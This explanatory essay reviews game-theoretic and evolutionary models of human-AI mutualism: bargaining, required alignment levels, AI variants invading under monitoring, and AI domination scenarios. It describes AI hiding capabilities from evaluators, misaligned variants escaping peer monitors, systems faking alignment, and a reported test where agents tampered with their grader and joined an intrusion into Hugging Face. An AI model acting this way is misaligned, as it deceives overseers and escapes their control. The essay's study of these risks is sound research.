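A relationship can also end because the payoffs change, even if neither side has changed strategy first. Suppose the translator and the agent play grim trigger at δ = 0.8, and each new version of the agent is better at doing the translator's half of the document itself. The agent's payoff from mutual defection then rises from 1 towards 3. Cooperating is worth 15 to the agent in total, while defecting is worth 5 plus an expected four rounds of the mutual-defection payoff. Once that payoff passes 2.5, the agent gains by defecting, and the translator's threat no longer deters it even though the threat hasn't changed.

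Mohseni models this process on a much larger scale, with humanity on one side and the world's AI systems on the other.

### Two benchmarks for being better off

Biologists call a relationship between two species a mutualism if both do better than they would without each other. Mohseni applies the same test to people and AI, using how well off people were before AI as the human baseline.

Bargaining theory uses a different benchmark, the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if they can't reach a deal. People who refuse a deal with powerful AI systems may not be able to return to the world before AI, because the systems might outbid them for land and energy. An agreement only has to give each side more than its disagreement point, so it can be peaceful and acceptable to both and still leave people worse off than if AI had never existed.

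In the model, people and AI systems divide one unit of resources. Before AI, people had the whole unit, which gave them a payoff of 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632. Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive for people. A share x then gives them a payoff of 1 − e^(−4x), so a quarter of the resources is enough to match their old payoff.

The AI side's output is κ(1 − x), where κ is its capability, provided that people get enough to keep supplying labour and infrastructure. Otherwise its output falls to a fraction θ of that. This fraction measures the AI's independence, from 0 if it can do nothing without people to 1 if it doesn't need them. The AI's payoff is

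(1 − α) × (its output) + α × (people's payoff)

where α is its alignment. If α is 0, the AI gives people resources only in return for what they supply. Mohseni calls a mutualism that would survive at α = 0 an exchange mutualism, and one that requires a higher α a care mutualism.

### What an AI pays when it doesn't care

Without people, an uncaring AI produces θκ. With them it produces κ(1 − x), so it gains from the relationship only if x is below 1 − θ. People need more than a quarter, so exchange can benefit both sides only if θ is below 0.75. (This assumes that keeping human labour and infrastructure going takes no more than a quarter of the resources.)

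| AI's independence (θ) | Largest share it would give up | People's payoff at that share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.86 |
| 0.75 | 25% | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 |

Capability cancels out of this calculation, so an AI that became a thousand times more capable but needed people just as much would be willing to give up the same share.

Whether people actually get that much depends on how the two sides bargain. Mohseni uses the Nash bargaining solution, which is a different idea from Nash equilibrium. It picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement points, with each gain raised to a power that represents that side's bargaining power. Suppose θ is 0.5 and people would lose half of their pre-AI payoff if talks failed:

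| AI's share of the bargaining power | People's share of resources | People's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 26% | 0.65 |
| 85% | 15% | 0.45 |
| Nearly 100% | 9.5% | 0.32 |

Only the first row describes a mutualism. In the other two rows, people still accept the deal because refusing would leave them with 0.316. In Mohseni's main illustration, the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power all rise together. Its growing bargaining power ends the exchange mutualism less than halfway to the point where its independence would have ended it.

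People also have leverage if they can damage the AI when talks fail. If θ is 1, they need to be able to destroy more than a quarter of its potential output. Sabotage that destroys 3 units of output is enough at κ = 10, where that is 30% of the total, but not at κ = 100, where it is only 3%. Even if the threat works, the result is not a mutualism, because the AI would be better off without people.

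Treating humanity as one bargainer makes people look stronger than they are. If several groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut each other until each gets only its disagreement payoff. In one of Mohseni's calculations, an elite of 5% controls the AI's computing supply and stays above its baseline without any alignment until θ passes 0.92. The majority needs an alignment of 0.81 when θ is 0.5. But that gap comes from assuming the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. With the same bargaining power and conflict losses as the elite, the majority would also need no alignment at θ = 0.5.

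### How much care full independence requires

When θ is 1, everything the AI leaves to people is a loss to its own output. Giving them a quarter of the resources costs it κ/4 in output and gives them 0.632. To be willing to do this, the AI needs

α × 0.632 > (1 − α) × κ/4

The second column below shows the resulting minimum alignment. The third column shows the minimum if the AI also has all the bargaining power and so chooses the division it likes best.

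| Capability (κ) | Minimum alignment | With all the bargaining power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.975 | 0.985 |
| 1,000 | 0.9975 | 0.9985 |

These figures depend on the units used to measure the two payoffs, so 0.975 isn't a target a developer could test for. Mohseni claims that the requirement approaches 1 in any fixed units if the AI's goals are insatiable, meaning that extra resources become ever more valuable to it, relative to people, as its capability grows.

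Much depends on the premise that the AI's goals are insatiable. Mohseni also solved the model for thousands of combinations of values, with and without this premise. Among cases where the AI was very independent, had most of the bargaining power and could make conflict very harmful to people, the median required alignment was 0.984 with insatiable goals and 0.511 without them.

Training may also produce an AI that cares about a measurable stand-in for people's payoff, such as their approval. Suppose its alignment is 0.975, but only half of the stand-in tracks how well off people are and the other half never changes. The AI then bargains like one with an alignment of 0.951, which is too low at κ = 100.

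### Promises that a stronger AI need not keep

Suppose people and AI have equal bargaining power today, so people get 0.65, and people can still halt the development of more capable AI. They expect that if development continues, the next AI will have nearly all the bargaining power and leave them with 0.32, so they halt development.

This may leave both sides worse off. If the next AI were twice as capable, an even split would give people 0.86 and the AI more than it has now. People would allow development to continue if today's AI could bind its successor to an even split. But once the successor has the upper hand, it has no reason to honour the promise. Mohseni concludes that people should build any mechanism for enforcing such promises while they can still halt development, because they would negotiate a later one from a weaker position.

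Moderate alignment can make this problem worse. In Mohseni's numerical example, people halt development, leaving both sides worse off, in 65% of the possible futures considered when alignment (α) is 0, in 86% when it is 0.8, and in none once it reaches 0.998. A moderately aligned AI gives people better terms today, so they have more to lose by continuing development, but it is not aligned enough to keep offering those terms when it is stronger.

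States face a similar problem. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) asks how the United States could credibly promise its adversaries not to abuse a decisive advantage gained from AI. It finds this hard if the adversaries are sure that the advantage is coming and that the United States would abuse it. If they are uncertain, which it considers more realistic, measures that demonstrate restraint might reassure them enough to keep them from starting a preventive war. Uncertainty about an AI system's motives might help in the same way, but it would also make trusting the system riskier for people.

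People also need to know when to halt an AI. Suppose they would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, and that continuing is worth 10 to the AI. If evaluators would catch it hiding its ability 40% of the time, hiding has an expected benefit of 6, so it's worthwhile if its drawbacks to the AI total less than that. An aligned AI has the same incentive, so hiding isn't evidence of bad motives, and the evaluation doesn't reveal which systems are dangerous. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

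### Variants that keep more for themselves

So far the AI side has acted as one player. Now suppose there are many AI variants, which grow in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves a quarter of its resources to people, and a misaligned one leaves nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources. Misaligned variants can invade an aligned population if the expected penalty, σq, is below 1/4, so evolutionary stability requires a penalty of at least that size. For example, if monitors take half of a misaligned variant's resources, they must catch at least half of the misaligned variants.

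When aligned variants give more to people, the penalty has to be larger. If they gave away half of their resources and monitors took half of an offender's resources, the monitors would have to catch every offender.

If AI systems from the same population do the monitoring, detection gets worse as misaligned variants spread. Suppose monitors catch 90% of offenders when almost every system is aligned, and that this rate falls in proportion to the share that is aligned. The tipping point is then

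1 − 0.25/(0.5 × 0.9) = 0.44

Misaligned variants die out if they make up less than 44% of the population and take over if they make up more. If the initial detection rate is 60%, the tipping point is only 17%. Monitors from outside the AI population would remove this tipping point, as long as they could still detect misaligned systems.

Developers can penalize a misaligned system by retiring it, and customers can do so by no longer using it, so the penalties don't have to come from a regulator. If developers and customers reliably do this, the variants that keep the most resources won't be the ones that spread. The invasion result therefore depends on how well the people choosing between systems can see what those systems do.

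### Objections to the premises

Mohseni assumes that AI will need people less as it becomes more capable. The most familiar objection is based on comparative advantage, which Smith (2024) applies to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. Suppose an hour of computing can either earn $1,000 in research or translate ten documents, while a person translates one document an hour. Giving the person a document frees computing time worth $100. The person can therefore earn up to $100 an hour, even though the AI is ten times faster.

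The argument depends on computing being scarce. If the same hour were worth only $10 in research, the person could earn at most $1. Smith reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* two years later and stressed that the argument shows only that such jobs are possible. *Why I'm worried about job loss* objects that comparative advantage does not determine wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains. In Mohseni's terms, comparative advantage means that θ is below 1, but people need θ to be below 0.75.

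Another objection is that AI may have goals that take few resources to satisfy. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* explains why this would matter. An AI that values every extra unit of resources equally and has a 50% chance of seizing all of them would need at least half to keep the peace. If its satisfaction instead grew with the square root of its resources, anything over a quarter would be enough. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends that developers consider satisfying an AI's unintended preferences when this takes few resources, as long as the AI isn't caught behaving dangerously. It acknowledges that this stops being a safeguard once such systems are vastly more powerful than humanity.

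*Can the AI be satisfied*, from If Anyone Builds It, replies that a single insatiable preference makes the whole set insatiable. This is true, but the AI could still prefer a secure deal if it gave that preference little weight or could pursue it only at great risk. Mohseni accepts that satiable goals would keep the required alignment well below 1. Some alignment would still be necessary if people also value being able to correct the AI, because even an AI with modest goals would rather avoid correction.

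Economic growth could have a similar effect by reducing the resources needed to support people. If AI made resources 40 times as productive in human hands, instead of four times, the minimum alignment at κ = 100 would fall from 0.975 to 0.80. Mohseni replies that technology can reduce the land, food and energy people need only up to a point, while an AI with an open-ended goal can use any amount.

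An AI that doesn't need people might leave them alone. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues that powerful agents with conflicting goals usually settle into mutualism, conflict avoidance or indifference. Mohseni agrees that people keep their baseline if the AI takes nothing they have. In that case, the mutualism would end without harming anyone. But people would be harmed if the AI wanted the same resources, which it could get by outbidding them in a market.

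Some very unequal biological partners have stayed together, such as animal cells and the mitochondria that supply their energy. Mohseni argues that such partnerships last because the stronger side still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. The microbe *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after gaining another way to perform their functions, and most of America's horses and mules disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Domestic animals can do well under human control, but in a similar relationship with AI, people would be in the animals' position.

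Finally, binding law might protect people whether or not the AI needs them. The rights to trade and own property that Salib and Goldstein propose deter an attack only while trade is worth something to the AI, so they stop protecting people as its dependence on them ends. Laws that bound the AI after that would need an enforcer it couldn't overpower. Mohseni argues that this enforcer would have to be another AI or a constraint built into the AI itself, and that either would have to be aligned. Law could still be useful, because it may be easier to build an AI that reliably enforces a few rules than one that cares about people in general. Mohseni's model doesn't compare how hard the two would be to build.

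### Helping people as insurance

In Mohseni's model of competing variants, penalties can protect aligned AI, but generosity never gives an AI an advantage. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines when generosity might help an AI. It studies lineages, which are groups of AI copies that share weights and infrastructure. One failure, such as a corrupted update or a power cut, can hit every copy in a lineage at once, and people then decide which copies to restore.

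In each training and deployment cycle, a copy either uses a fraction c of its resources to help people or uses everything to multiply. A lineage in which no copy helps grows fastest until the first failure, then disappears if people restore only helpers and the lineage can't restore itself. A lineage in which every copy helps survives the failure but grows more slowly, because every copy gives up the fraction c in every cycle. In the long run, the fastest-growing lineage is often a mixture, in which the helpers keep the lineage from disappearing after a failure and the other copies multiply faster.

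Suppose a failure occurs with probability p in each cycle. After a failure, people restore a helper with probability s and a non-helper with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they target their support. Let h be the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of what people can do for it. The share of helpers that natural selection favours is

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)h/(2s − 1)

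or zero if this is negative. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second reflects the restoration that non-helpers get by mistake, and the third the lineage's own capacity. If failures occur in 2% of cycles and helping costs 10% of a copy's resources, the results are:

| People's accuracy (s) | AI's own restoration capacity (h) | Share of copies that help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
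| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 90% | 0 | 8% |
| 85% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0% |

Two conditions must hold for AI to be helpful. People must target their support with an accuracy above 85.5%, even if AI can't restore itself at all. AI's ability to restore itself must also be less than about a fifth of people's ability to restore it, even if people never make a mistake. Depending on people therefore isn't enough to make AI helpful. If people restored all copies equally, a lineage could depend on them completely and still gain nothing by helping them.

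Selection can also erode this dependence. With s at 90%, each unit of resources that a lineage spends on helping people brings it extra restoration equal to 8 times what a copy gets when people restore it. If spending on its own backup systems brought more than that, selection would favour switching entirely to backups, and helping would drop to zero at once. An increase in AI copies can have the same effect without any new technology. If people can restore only a fixed amount, doubling the number of copies halves what each one gets. That would raise h from 0.1 to 0.2, and with perfect targeting the share of helpers would fall from 10% to less than 1%.

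Rewards in normal times work much better than restoration alone. Suppose people also give extra computing or money to copies they judge helpful, and s is the accuracy of those judgements. Selection favours a lineage in which every copy helps if the reward, multiplied by 2s − 1, makes up for the growth a copy loses by helping. At 90% accuracy, a reward worth 12.5% of a copy's normal growth would be enough.

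### Who does the rewarding

Judging which AI systems deserve support takes effort, while everyone may share the benefits of living with helpful AI. Lo and Zhao model this with some people who make the effort to target their support and others who support AI systems indiscriminately. If both groups benefit equally from helpful AI, the indiscriminate supporters always do better and take over. Rewarding the right systems is then a public good that selection among people eliminates.

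If people who target their support keep some of the benefit, the outcome depends on how many of them there are. With the numbers above and no self-restoration, at least 71% of people would have to target perfectly before selection favoured any help. Below that level, people who target carefully give something up and get nothing in return. A small movement of conscientious users would therefore probably fail, even if a large one could sustain itself.

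In this model, people's habits spread through reproduction over generations, which is far too slow to apply to the next few decades of AI. People can also solve public-good problems in other ways. For example, a government agency could evaluate AI systems and charge everyone for the service, so nobody could avoid paying. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions could change their results.

### When some alignment is too little

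A lineage chooses its share of helpers to suit its own growth, and people may need a larger share. Lo and Zhao assume that helpers raise human population growth, that other copies lower it, and that both effects increase as AI becomes more abundant. If one helper does as much good as five non-helpers do harm, and AI's influence can grow without limit, people need more than one copy in six to help.

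If AI can restore itself 1% as well as people can, selection favours some help once people's accuracy passes 86%, but it favours enough to sustain the human population only above 98%. Between those levels, AI systems keep helping people while the human population declines towards zero. This assumes that the AI population can outgrow the human one without human support. If AI can't restore itself at all, it can't drive people to extinction, because each failure would do more damage to the AI population as fewer people remained to repair it.

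Early luck can matter when people's ability to restore AI grows with their numbers. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 different sequences of failures from the same starting conditions, with a required share of 32%. Alignment rose above that share within ten human generations in 52% of the simulations. Frequent early failures helped people by slowing the AI population's growth, which gave people time to become numerous enough for AI to gain by helping them.

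Lo and Zhao add to Mohseni's advice on penalties by warning that a penalty can be too large. Suppose helping reduces a system's growth by 10%, faking help reduces it by 15%, escaping human control reduces it by 20%, and evaluators misjudge 10% of systems. Genuine compliance then grows fastest only if a system judged unhelpful loses between 12% and 56% of its growth. A weaker penalty doesn't deter selfishness, and a stronger one hurts misjudged honest systems enough to make faking more attractive. When evaluation is poor, a penalty large enough to stop Mohseni's misaligned variants may therefore favor those that are good at looking aligned.

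There is some evidence that AI systems respond to evaluation in this way. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 test at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of the agents took part in an intrusion into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Lo and Zhao call their thresholds theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because quantities such as the risk of shared failures and the accuracy of people's targeting are hard to estimate. The insurance also works only if a lineage's copies act independently, since a mixture would not protect the lineage if they all made the same choice in every cycle.

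### A model in which the partnership lasts

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Its equations describe the physical, psychological and social condition of people and AI systems, and how far the systems may develop. A version with one number for each side shows how they work. Let H be the condition of people and A the condition of AI:

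rate of change of H = 1 + A − 2H − H³

rate of change of A = 1 + H − 2A − A³

The 1 is outside support, and the next term is the benefit from the other side. The term with the 2 represents governance and other restraints, and the cubed term prevents runaway growth. From any starting point, both sides settle at 0.68. Each would settle at 0.45 alone, so the relationship is a mutualism.

Chakraborty proves a general version of this result. If the restraints are stronger than the mutual reinforcement, as they are here (2 versus 1), there is exactly one resting point, and the system reaches it from any starting point. Stronger governance makes this condition easier to meet. But the theorem guarantees only that the relationship settles. If we raise the 2 to 10, the system is even more stable, but both sides settle at 0.11.

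Changing how each side affects the other shows which assumption matters most:

| Relationship | People settle at | AI settles at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each side benefits the other | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| AI benefits people but gains nothing from them | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| AI harms people and gains nothing from them | 0.26 | 0.45 |

Every row has a single stable resting point. People lose only a little when AI stops needing them, because in these equations they still benefit from a thriving AI. They fall below 0.45, the level they would have alone, only when AI's success comes at their expense. Mohseni builds in that rivalry by having the two sides divide a fixed amount of resources. Chakraborty's full model includes conflict, but as a loss in a single function that people and AI both act to increase, so neither side can gain from a conflict that hurts the other.

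Other assumptions widen the gap between the three models:

| | Mohseni | Lo and Zhao | Chakraborty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's need for people | Falls as capability grows | Can fall through backups or population growth | Fixed |
| Limit on what AI wants or how far it grows | None, if goals are insatiable | None, if AI can grow without human support | Growth limits itself |
| Enforcement | Weakens if AI systems monitor each other | Costs people effort, and they may stop | Set from outside the model |

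Chakraborty's simulations are less reassuring than the theorem. They track human well-being, AI development, governance and conflict from 1,225 starting points. Of these, 52.5% end in coexistence, 40.5% in domination by AI and 7% in a lasting relationship that brings little benefit. The theorem's condition can't hold in these simulations, because it would make every starting point lead to the same outcome. The initial level of AI development influences the outcome most. Runs that begin with weak or moderately developed AI mostly reach coexistence, whatever the initial governance, while those that begin with highly developed AI end in domination.
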